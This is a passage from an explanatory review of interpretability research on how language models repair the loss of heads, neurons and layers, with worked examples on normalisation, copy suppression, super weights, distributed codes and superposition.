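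*Conditional Co-Ablation* extends the freezing test to other groups of heads. In each of 12 tests, the researchers removed a group of heads, then froze each remaining head in turn to measure how much it contributed to the repair. These measurements agreed with their ranking of likely backups better than chance in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method identified the name movers' backups well, but it predicts repair only weakly for other groups. In eight models other than GPT-2, the heads it selected explained more of the response to an ablation than random heads did. In three of those models, however, they explained no more than heads chosen by the simpler criterion of similar function.

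*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four models use to represent whether something is alive. The researchers then removed these connections and ran the same search on what was left, but found almost nothing that could do the same job. They note that a search for small groups of connections could have missed a backup spread over many.

### Changing a single neuron

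The most direct evidence about neurons comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to judge whether simple factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each statement, they took the average logit of words for the right verdict and subtracted the average logit of words for the wrong one. They then added the results for the two statements to get the pair's score.

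In each model, one or two core neurons had a very large effect on the verdict. Giving them the activations they had on the partner statement lowered the score by 53 to 57 percent. In Llama 3 8B, changing a single neuron in layer 18 lowered it from 7.78 to 3.67. These are total effects, measured after all later components had responded, so repair was far from complete.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later neurons reacted. They changed the core neurons' activations by a chosen amount and, in that altered network, replaced one later neuron's activation with its value on the partner statement. The resulting fall in the score is that neuron's contribution to the verdict, and a negative contribution means that the neuron worked against it. The table gives one later neuron from each model:

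| Model | Later neuron | Contribution in the intact model | With core neurons at partner's values | With core neurons moved four times as far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Layer 23, no. 8972 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 38, no. 7088 | −2.14 | +1.09 | +3.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Layer 27, no. 13033 | −5.74 | −1.01 | +8.73 |
| Mistral 7B | Layer 31, no. 8773 | −1.52 | +0.07 | +3.17 |

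In the intact model, all four neurons worked against the right verdict. As the core neurons' signal weakened and reversed, the four opposed that verdict less or began to support it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that later neurons like these always oppose the core neurons in proportion to their signal, and that ablation merely reveals this. After an ordinary ablation, the four would look like backups that had switched on, though on this account nothing had.

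To test the idea, they expressed every change to a core neuron as a dose. If a is the neuron's normal activation, m is the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner statement, and v is the value the researcher inserts, the dose is

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose λ of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. A later component's contribution should follow a straight line, E(λ) = own + γλ, where "own" is its contribution at dose 0 and γ measures how strongly it depends on the core neurons. Components with a negative γ are counterweights. A line through the first two values for the Gemma neuron has a slope γ of about −1.6.

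If a backup switched on only after a serious loss, its response would instead stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The median error was 9 percent of a component's range of responses. Of 81 later components, including single neurons and directions in the weights of attention heads, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The responses follow a line only within the natural range of activations, and they level off beyond a dose of −1.

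The dose also helps explain why different kinds of ablation give different results. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2:

| Value inserted | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |
| Mean (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | −1 | −1 |

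Zeroing the neuron on the false statement doubles its signal for "false" instead of removing it. On the true statement, zeroing reverses the signal and makes it twice as strong. The researcher does not control the size of either change, and it would differ for another pair of statements. Ahmad and colleagues think these uncontrolled changes are one reason self-repair has looked so irregular. They may explain part of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens, but the new experiments covered only one task, at one position in the text, and did not test this explanation on ordinary prose.

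The researchers' choice of neurons also limits the conclusions. They selected core neurons for their large total effects, so a neuron whose loss the network repaired completely could not have been selected. They chose the later components because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. The 52 counterweights therefore show that single neurons can take part in self-repair, but not what share of all neurons do, or how often a network compensates for the loss of a typical neuron.

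### Corrections between neighbouring layers

If later components oppose earlier ones all the time, the opposition should be visible without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for it by measuring the cosine similarity between what different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Over about 100,000 tokens, neighbouring layers in five of seven model families had an average similarity of about −0.2, and in some cases as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

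If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors would almost never have a similarity below −0.1. In OLMo 7B, the pattern had not appeared after 5 percent of the training steps. It was visible in the middle layers after 21 percent, and then strengthened and spread.

Two successive layers can produce opposite outputs because the second responds to the first or because both respond to the same earlier input. To distinguish these cases, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of the first layer's contribution and found that the second adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Removing the first layer would then also remove the correction, so the network would lose less than that layer's direct effect suggests.

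This cannot fully explain self-repair. GPT-2 has the best-documented backup heads, but it was one of the two families without the pattern. In the other five families, the corrections were strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, while much of the self-repair measured by McGrath and colleagues and by Rushing and Nanda followed ablations in later layers.

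## What causes self-repair, and where it fails

Some self-repair involves no change in any later component, because it comes from the model's final normalisation step.

### Normalisation

The divisor in this step, S, is proportional to the length of the final vector. If an ablation shortens the vector, the divisor falls to S′, and every other component's contribution grows by a factor of S/S′.

Rushing and Nanda derived the effect for a head in the last layer, whose output goes straight into the final vector r. Let Δ be the change in the head's output and u the direction for the correct token. The intact logit is r·u/S, and after the ablation it is

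(r + Δ)·u / S′ = (S/S′) · (r·u/S) + (S/S′) · (Δ·u/S)

The first bracket is the old logit, and the second is the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting the old logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, the ablation removes all of that effect, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Without the rescaling it would have fallen by 0.5, so self-repair is 0.19. A ratio this close to 1 still matters because it multiplies the whole logit, and the head supplied only a twentieth of that logit.

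| S/S′ | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.02 | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1.053 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | +0.45 | 0.95 |

Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head in the last layer can shorten the final vector by about 5 percent. Rescaling the vector to its original length multiplies it by about 1.053, which in this example completely hides the effect of removing the head. The rescaling stretches all the logits away from their average by the same factor. This makes the model more confident in the token it already ranked highest, whether or not that token is correct, but doesn't replace what the head computed.

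Zeroing the head usually shortens the vector. The vector is the sum o + q, where o is the head's output and q is everything else, so its squared length is ‖q‖² + 2q·o + ‖o‖². Zeroing the head leaves only ‖q‖², which is smaller unless q points strongly against o. That is unlikely when the head has a large direct effect, because other components are probably promoting the same token. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with another of similar length, so the vector shrinks less. The mean of many outputs is usually shorter than a single output, so mean ablation should shrink the vector by an intermediate amount.

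The measurements follow this order. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio was above 1 on all of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75 percent under mean ablation and 90.66 percent under resample ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation could raise the logit of the correct token even though the head had been promoting that token. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three kinds of ablation gave similar ratios.

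In their introduction, Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of self-repair to normalisation, but they calculated this figure as a share of the head's direct effect. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 1 and self-repair restores 0.6, of which 0.3 comes from normalisation, then normalisation accounts for 30 percent of the direct effect but half of the self-repair. Because they capped each token's percentage at 0 and 100, an average of 30 percent could also mean that normalisation restored the whole direct effect on about 30 percent of tokens and nothing on the rest. They treat the figure as a rough indication that the effect exists.

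Normalisation explains less in two later experiments. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a test on GPT-2 that fixed the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact model. The backup heads kept about 80 percent of the importance they usually gain when the name movers are removed, while the average gain for the other heads disappeared. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses of the three later neurons they checked. In the most striking responses, a neuron switched from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. Normalisation could not have caused this, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. However, they replaced their core neurons' activations with those from a partner statement instead of deleting the neurons, so the final vector did not have to shrink. They say the 4.5 percent figure does not apply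 to deletion.

### Neurons that subtract less

Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's reason to subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues called the subtraction erasure, and Rushing and Nanda call its disappearance after an ablation "anti-erasure". A true backup can produce exactly the same measurements:

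| | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Head, before removal | +1 | +1 |
| Later component, before | −0.7 | 0 |
| Later component, after | 0 | +0.7 |
| Total before | 0.3 | 1 |
| Total after | 0 | 0.7 |
| Self-repair | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In both cases the logit falls by 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7, but the backup preserves most of what the head did, while nothing of it is left in the erasure case. Researchers therefore cannot determine from a self-repair score alone whether the network still performs the function. They also have to look at what the later component did before the ablation.

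Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair in single neurons in the last MLP block of Pythia-160M. They removed an attention head just before this block and picked, for each token, the neuron that compensated most for its removal. On most tokens, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the removal and lowered it less afterwards. The block as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole block would have missed the neuron's negative effect.

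In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda often found that a few neurons together accounted for most of the last MLP block's net repair. In over 40 percent of cases, a single one of the block's 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect. About 60 percent of the neurons hardly changed. The other 40 percent made small changes that mostly cancelled out, but their absolute sizes added up to a non-negligible total, so the repair involves more than a few specialised neurons.

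The neurons that do the most repair vary from token to token. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where the Pythia-160M head received the most repair and listed the ten neurons that contributed most on each. No neuron appeared in more than 16 percent of these lists. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons suppress different groups of related words. A researcher who tested only one prompt might label a neuron as the repairer of this head, but the label would be wrong for most other prompts.

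The weights partly predict which neurons will respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the output vector of each core neuron with the weights that later components use to read the residual stream. The more closely the two aligned, the more strongly the later component responded when the core neuron changed, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, alignment does not predict whether a component will oppose or support the core neuron, and it predicts how much the component matters in the intact model about as well as it predicts the response.

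### A head that suppresses copying

Attention heads can also counteract what earlier layers predict. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one such head in GPT-2 small, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0). Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. L10H7 attends to earlier occurrences of whatever token the model is predicting, so here it attends to "love". It then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

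McDougall and colleagues first checked both steps in the weights. When they gave the head the prediction direction of each token in the vocabulary, it attended most to that same token in 95.7 percent of cases. For 84.7 percent of tokens, attending to the token put its own logit among the ten that the head lowered most. They then ran the model on ordinary web text and removed everything the head did except copy suppression, which preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

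If a component that predicts a copied word is missing, L10H7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured this effect on a task where the model must supply the right name. L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, normally lower the right name's logit. When the name movers were ablated, both heads lowered it less, and together they accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair on this task.

The two suppressing heads can also cover for each other. When L10H7 suppresses a token, the model predicts that token less strongly, so L11H10 suppresses it less. If L10H7 is missing, the model still predicts the token strongly, and L11H10 suppresses it instead. This is actual repair, and it happens through the same mechanism that made both heads look like repairers on the name task.

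### Backups and passive effects

In the intact model, the name movers' output makes the backup name movers attend less to the right name and the suppressing heads attend more to it. When the name movers are removed, the backups attend more to the name and raise its score by copying it, while the suppressing heads attend less to it and stop lowering its score.

It is still unclear what triggers the backups when the name movers are missing, but most backups must depend on something the name movers write besides the name itself. The name movers write a vector that points towards the right name's logit. When McDougall and colleagues removed only this direction from the change that the backups received, most backups responded much as before.

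Ahmad and colleagues extend their argument about counterweights to this task. Of the ten heads their method could test, seven responded linearly, all as counterweights. They conclude that the reported backups did not switch on either.

A component can be a backup even if its output changes linearly, with no sudden switch, as another component is removed. In the self-repair example with two neurons, B outputs ReLU(x − A). If we lower A gradually from x to 0, B rises linearly from 0 to x. B therefore contributes nothing in the intact network and fully replaces A once A is gone, which is what people normally mean by a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also reports a gradual response, with GPT-2's backups contributing more as the researchers removed more of the name movers. In both cases, the link from the first component to the second exists all along. It is more useful to distinguish components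 that can do the missing work from those that only stop counteracting it.

### Why networks might repair themselves

Models don't lose components in ordinary use, so it isn't obvious why training would produce self-repair. McGrath and colleagues note that it seems like a waste of parameters. They found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, and suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, acting as "natural dropout". Networks that could tolerate such failures would then learn better. They call this a conjecture, and no one has yet observed such breakage in these experiments.

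Self-repair might also be a by-product of components that restrain confident predictions, which can lower a language model's loss because confident mistakes raise it sharply. Removing L10H7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may form both to restrain overconfidence and to correct earlier heads that copy words too readily. A third possible reason is to counter GPT-2's tendency to predict the current token again, which arises because it uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. But the Pythia models use separate matrices and still have a weaker form of copy suppression, so this cannot be the only reason.

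The most general proposal is the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer treats its input as a guess at the final output and tries to reduce the remaining error. Suppose the error starts at 16 and each of four layers removes half of what is left:

| | Layer 1 removes | Layer 2 removes | Layer 3 removes | Layer 4 removes | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
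| Without layer 1 | – | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Without layer 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | – | 2 |

Layer 1 removes 8 units of error, but deleting it increases the final error by only 1, because the later layers receive a larger error and remove more. They make up for seven eighths of its direct effect, though none of them is a dedicated backup. Layer 4 removes only 1 unit, and deleting it also increases the final error by 1, because there is no later layer to compensate. The two layers would therefore look equally important if measured by ablation, but layer 1 would look eight times as important if measured by direct effect.

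Several findings fit the hypothesis. Applying the final scoring step to the residual stream after an intermediate layer often gives a rough version of the final prediction. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads in GPT-2's later layers the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to copy names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal and that the name movers normally act on it first.

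Some heads also respond to their own output. Researchers added the output of one head in GPT-2 medium back into that head's input, multiplied by 1, 3 or 5. The more they added, the less the head contributed, as if its task were already done. But other heads contributed more when they received their own output. A simple account in which heads contribute less as the error shrinks would not predict this.

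The corrections between neighbouring layers offer partial support. When Patrawala and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer sometimes stopped opposing that contribution and began writing in the same direction. They also calculated how a layer responds to small changes along different directions in its input. If the response is λ times the change, λ = −1 means the layer removes the change completely, and a positive λ means it adds more of the same. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the main directions in the first layer's output had λ values that clustered near −1 and near 0.5. The second layer therefore cancelled some parts of the first layer's output and strengthened others, instead of shrinking all of it equally.

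Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones. For the number 1,808,202, one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the last token, and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this idea directly. The opposition they found also occurs only in the very next layer, while repair often comes from later layers, as it did between layers 18 and 20 in McGrath and colleagues' example.

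Other evidence counts against iterative inference as a general account. Rushing and Nanda informally observed no sign of self-repair for two basic kinds of head, those that attend to the previous token and those that continue a repeated sequence. Some tasks also depend on steps in a fixed order, such as the name task, where certain heads have to mark the repeated name before the name movers can avoid it. If such a step fails, a later head cannot simply correct the guess, because the layers that use the result have already run. Iterative inference may therefore be a better description of tasks that many components can do separately, such as copying a name, than of tasks in which one component prepares the input for another.

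### Surviving the loss of whole layers

Networks with residual streams can often lose whole layers and keep working. Veit and colleagues (2016), cited by McGrath and colleagues, removed layers from trained image classifiers of this kind. They concluded that such a network behaves like a collection of shallower networks, in which the most effective paths are short and layers often do not depend on one another.

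Two blocks, f and g, show what a path is. Each adds its output to the stream. If both are linear, the final result is

x + f(x) + g(x) + g(f(x))

This sum has four paths, one through neither block, one through each block alone, and one through both. Deleting f leaves x + g(x). A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block breaks half of them. Among the paths that pass through exactly k blocks, it breaks k/n. With 50 blocks, that is 10 percent of the paths through 5 blocks and 50 percent of the paths through 25. If short paths carry most of the signal, losing one block does little harm. Without the residual stream, the only path would run through every block, and deleting any block would break it.

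Real blocks are not linear, so describing a network as a set of paths is only approximate. The description still explains how a network could keep working after a deletion without any self-repair, since the unbroken paths are unaffected.

Language models are robust in similar ways. Patrawala and colleagues cite work by Lad and colleagues (2024), who found that language models tolerate having their layers swapped. *PIP* (2025) describes a method for shrinking language models that picks out the critical layers and removes others. It gives these perplexities for three models from the older OPT family:

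| Model | Intact | About 12% of layers removed | About 21% removed | About 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 98.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 13.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 35.3 |

OPT-1.3B has 24 layers, so the first column corresponds to removing three of them. Removing a similar share did less damage to the larger models. The removed layers were carefully chosen, and removing random ones would probably do more damage. The damage grew faster than the number of layers removed, as expected if the remaining layers can absorb small changes but not large ones.

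### Neurons and weights that nothing replaces

Removing much less can do far more harm. The one or two core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found in each model accounted for more than half of its ability to tell true statements from false ones. Later neurons made up for some of the loss, but how much varied between models. In Gemma 2 9B, a single later neuron restored 17 percent of the loss on true statements and 25 percent of the loss on false ones. In Llama 3 8B, cancelling the corresponding neuron's response on true statements changed the remaining score by less than 2 percent.

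A counterweight is a poor substitute for a core neuron. A straight-line fit to the Gemma neuron's responses puts its contribution at about −0.5 when the core signal is absent, so it would still push slightly against the right verdict. It supports that verdict only when the core neurons push the wrong way, because it opposes them. To replace the core neurons, a later component would need another source of information about whether the statement was true.

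In the extreme case, researchers reported in 2024 that some language models fail after losing a single weight, one of a few "super weights". A super weight is typically one number in one MLP neuron's output vector. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test by setting such weights to zero. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose to 3,663 times its original value. In OLMo-7B, it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, about 4,400 times its original value. By comparison, removing ten of OPT-6.7B's 32 layers less than tripled its perplexity.

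Accuracy on a test of four-option science questions fell to 27.0 percent in OLMo-1B, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. In OLMo-7B it fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. Subramanian and colleagues explain that a damaged model that can no longer produce text may still rank four answers correctly. Performance, measured by perplexity, also collapsed in Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B.

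The critical weights are the ones that produce enormous activations. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples. Size alone does not make a weight critical. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen only for their large size had no measurable effect. These models may have no super weights, or the search may have missed them.

This constancy may be one reason why nothing replaces the spikes, although the experiments do not test it. A name mover's signal differs from one sentence to the next, so later components can learn to respond to different amounts of it. If a spike is present in every text, later weights can come to rely on it as a fixed part of their input, and training includes no examples from which a component could learn to work without it.

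Normalisation probably makes matters worse. In most current models, each block normalises its input. If a vector has 4,096 entries, of which one is 1,000 and the rest are 1, its root mean square is about 15.7. Removing the spike lowers it to 1, so normalisation makes every other entry about 16 times larger than the next block normally receives. This rescaling hides the loss of one head when the ratio is 1.02, but at a ratio of 16 it can badly distort the input to every later block, including any that might otherwise have compensated.

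Super weights also seem to be closely adapted to the rest of the network. Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on the science questions while changing only its largest weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them. However many they trained, accuracy fell from 60.7 percent to about 25 percent, the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix, accuracy rose to 64.2 percent. They selected the first group by size, so it must have included many weights that are not individually critical. Still, the result suggests that the other weights depend on these staying close to their pretrained values, and that even small adjustments are harmful unless the other weights can adjust too.

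## Why one concept is spread over many neurons

Losing one neuron often does little harm because the network stores nothing in that neuron alone. Several neurons may each represent part of a concept, and each may also help represent many other concepts. Researchers have studied such distributed codes since the 1980s. The 2026 dispute over single neurons is partly about how common these codes are and why training produces them.

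### Local and distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described two ways for a network to represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. A network can combine the two by using separate modules for very different kinds of thing and distributed representations within each module.

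The training data don't determine which code a network will use. Smolensky pointed out in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that hidden units represent neither inputs nor outputs, so the training examples never include target values for them.

A small example shows how a distributed code can save units. Suppose a dot can appear at five positions on a line. A local code needs five units, but three are enough if each responds to three neighbouring positions:

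| Position of the dot | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | on | on |
| 4 | off | on | on |
| 5 | off | off | on |

Every position has its own pattern. The label "responds to positions 2 to 4" is correct for unit B, but we cannot work out where the dot is from B alone.

Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding and calculated how much it gains. Let n units each respond to a round zone of radius r in a space with k dimensions. The code changes whenever a moving point crosses the edge of a zone, and a straight line crosses every zone whose centre lies within r of it. The number of positions that the code can distinguish along the line is therefore proportional to

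n · r^(k−1)

Describing a short edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers, so k = 6. Doubling the radius of the region each unit responds to then makes the code 32 times as accurate, although each unit becomes less specific. With one unit for every distinguishable edge, doubling the accuracy would take 64 times as many units.

Coarse coding fails when too many features are present at once. Dots at positions 1 and 4 together switch on all three units, just as a single dot at position 3 does. The method therefore needs sparse features, meaning that only a few of the possible features are present at once. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggested that the zones should be about as wide as the usual distance between features.

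### What a network gains by spreading a concept

The most obvious benefit of spreading concepts over many neurons is that the same number of neurons can represent more of them. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton asks whether we have a neuron for a big yellow Volkswagen. With ten sizes, ten colours and ten makes of car, a local code needs 1,000 units, one for each combination, while separate units for each size, colour and make total 30. But if a big yellow Volkswagen and a small red Ford are both in view, the 30 units cannot show which colour belongs to which car. The 1986 paper calls this the binding problem, and solving it takes at least some units that respond to combinations.

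A distributed code can save units even when the things it represents have nothing in common. Hinton and colleagues considered a network that links the spelling of words to their meanings, which is a nearly arbitrary pairing. Each unit in the middle layer responds to a set of w words, and each word activates u of these units. A feature of meaning, such as "is an animal", switches on only if every active unit supports it. The chance that a feature switches on wrongly is

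f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

where p is the share of words that have this feature. A unit's set contains w − 1 words besides the correct one, so (1 − p)^(w−1) is the chance that none of them has the feature. The error occurs only if all u units fail to rule it out.

With w = 40 and u = 10, the network needs a quarter as many middle units as there are words. If 1 percent of words have the feature, f is about 0.000013. If 20 percent have it, f is 0.998, and the code is useless. So sharing units between unrelated words works very well, but only for rare features.

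Spreading a concept also protects it against noise and damage. If 100 neurons carry the same signal with independent noise, their average has a tenth of one neuron's noise. In the example with the dot, losing unit B makes position 1 look like position 2 and position 4 look like position 5, but position 3 still has its own pattern. In a local code, losing a unit would remove one position entirely.

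Hinton and colleagues saw the same thing in a network that had learned to link 20 three-letter words to random meanings through 20 middle units. It was right 99.9 percent of the time. After they removed one middle unit, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, typically spread over several words. In 83 of these errors, it produced exactly the meaning of another word, because the meaning units also influenced one another and pulled a damaged pattern towards the nearest familiar one. In another test, they added noise to the weights and retrained the network on most of the words. It also improved on the words they had left out, without needing spare copies of them, because every weight helped to encode every word.

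The third gain is generalisation. Suppose the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla each contain four active units, three of which are the same. A network learns that chimpanzees like onions by raising the "likes onions" weight of each active chimpanzee unit by 0.25. The score for chimpanzees is then 1 and the score for gorillas is 0.75, even though the network was not trained on any facts about gorillas. In a local code, the gorilla's score would still be 0. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training lowers the weights of the shared ape units, so the preference comes to depend on the unit specific to chimpanzees.

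### When single neurons are special

If a concept occupies a combination of neurons, one may ask why researchers should look at individual neurons at all, instead of at any other direction in the layer's activation space. In a purely linear layer, there is no reason to. Let a layer compute h = Ax and the next one y = Bh. Rotate h by any rotation matrix Q, and let the next layer undo the rotation:

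h′ = QAx

y = (BQᵀ)h′ = BQᵀQAx = BAx

For any input, the network gives the same output with h′ as with h, even though each entry of h′ mixes all the entries of h. Nothing in training favors h over h′, so labelling the entries of h means labelling an arbitrary choice of axes.

Smolensky examined this problem in *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models*, a chapter in Rumelhart and McClelland's two-volume edited collection (1986). Describing a network by its units is equivalent to describing it by patterns over those units when the network is linear, but not when the units are nonlinear.

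Rotating a vector before applying ReLU and rotating it back afterward can change the result, because ReLU cuts off negative values only along the neuron axes. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1).

Researchers use the term "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture singles out in this way. The MLP neurons in a transformer have a privileged basis, but the entries of the residual stream don't, at least in principle, because every component reads from the stream and writes to it through weight matrices that could be adjusted to compensate for a rotation. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align features with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

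### Are random directions just as good?

The first well-known test suggested that individual neurons are no more meaningful than random directions in activation space, even in nonlinear networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched images that the network had not trained on for those that most activated a given hidden unit. They then did the same for a random direction v, choosing the images with the largest φ(x)·v, where φ(x) is the vector of all activations in the layer.

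In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and the images with the highest values along one random direction in activation space shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues found similar results for AlexNet and concluded that the information was in "the space, rather than the individual units".

They judged the rows of images by eye, however, and looked only at the strongest responses. Similar images tend to have similar activation vectors in a late layer, so the images that produce the strongest responses along almost any direction will probably have something in common. A test like this can show that random directions look meaningful, but it is too weak to rule out that neurons look more meaningful.

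Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a count. They assembled images in which people had marked where each of 1,197 concepts appeared, usually down to the pixel. For each unit, they:

1. found the threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5 percent of all image positions;
2. marked the regions of each image where the activation was above the threshold;
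3. divided the area where these regions overlapped a concept by the total area that either covered;
4. counted the unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio was above 0.04.

"Network Dissection" randomly rotated the activation space of a 256-unit layer, the last it tested in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The number of different concepts detected by individual units fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The network could still classify images just as well, because the next layer could undo the rotation exactly.

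If random directions were as interpretable as neurons, the rotation should have swapped some detectable concepts for others without reducing their number. The result therefore contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion and agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that removing a unit harmed particular classes more than removing a random direction did. However, a ratio of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8 percent of their area. The test also counts a unit as detecting nothing if what it detects is outside the 1,197 concepts.

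*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, compares detectors for the same concept before and after the rotation. For most concepts, a single unit matched the concept better than any rotated direction did.

Some directions can be more interpretable than individual neurons, even when neurons are far more interpretable than random directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a search for interpretable directions using an automatic measure of interpretability. Some of the directions it found, including combinations of only a few neurons, were more interpretable than the neurons themselves.

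### Superposition

An influential explanation for why features might not line up with neurons is that there are too many of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network small enough to understand completely. It has to squeeze a list of features x through a smaller number of dimensions and then recover it:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The matrix WᵀW contains the dot products of these directions. Its diagonal entries show how much each feature contributes to its own reading, and its off-diagonal entries show how much it contributes to the readings of other features, which is called interference.

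Take three features and two dimensions. The three directions can have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. With b = 0, the network gives:

| Active features | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU clips the interference of −0.5 on the other two outputs to 0, so the feature is recovered exactly. When two are active, they partly cancel, and each reads as 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel completely.

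Whether it is better to fit all three features into two dimensions, despite the errors, depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. If we instead give two features a dimension each and always guess the average, p, for the third, the expected squared error is p(1 − p).

With three overlapping directions, the error is 0.5 when exactly two features are active, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p), and 3 when all three are active, which happens with probability p³. The expected error is therefore 1.5p²(1 + p).

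| Probability that a feature is active | Error with two features stored | Error with three overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

Overlapping features gives a smaller error than leaving one out whenever p is below 1/3, and at p = 0.01 the error is about 65 times smaller. Leaving out a feature causes error every time that feature appears, whereas overlap causes error only when two features appear together, which is much rarer if both are sparse. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of switch in trained networks. When features were common, the networks stored only the most important ones, and as features became rarer, they stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

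Spaces with more dimensions have room for far more features, because random directions in them are nearly at right angles. In m dimensions, reading one feature while k others are active typically gives an error of about √(k/m). With 4,096 dimensions, the error is about 0.1 when 40 others are active and 0.3 when 400 are. Storing more features doesn't increase this typical error if the number active at once stays the same, but it gives more chances for some inactive feature to look active by accident.

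No nonlinearity acts on the two numbers in h, so they correspond to the residual stream rather than to the neurons of an MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues also tested a version with a ReLU on h. Its units tended to respond to one feature each when features were common, but more of them became polysemantic when features were rare.

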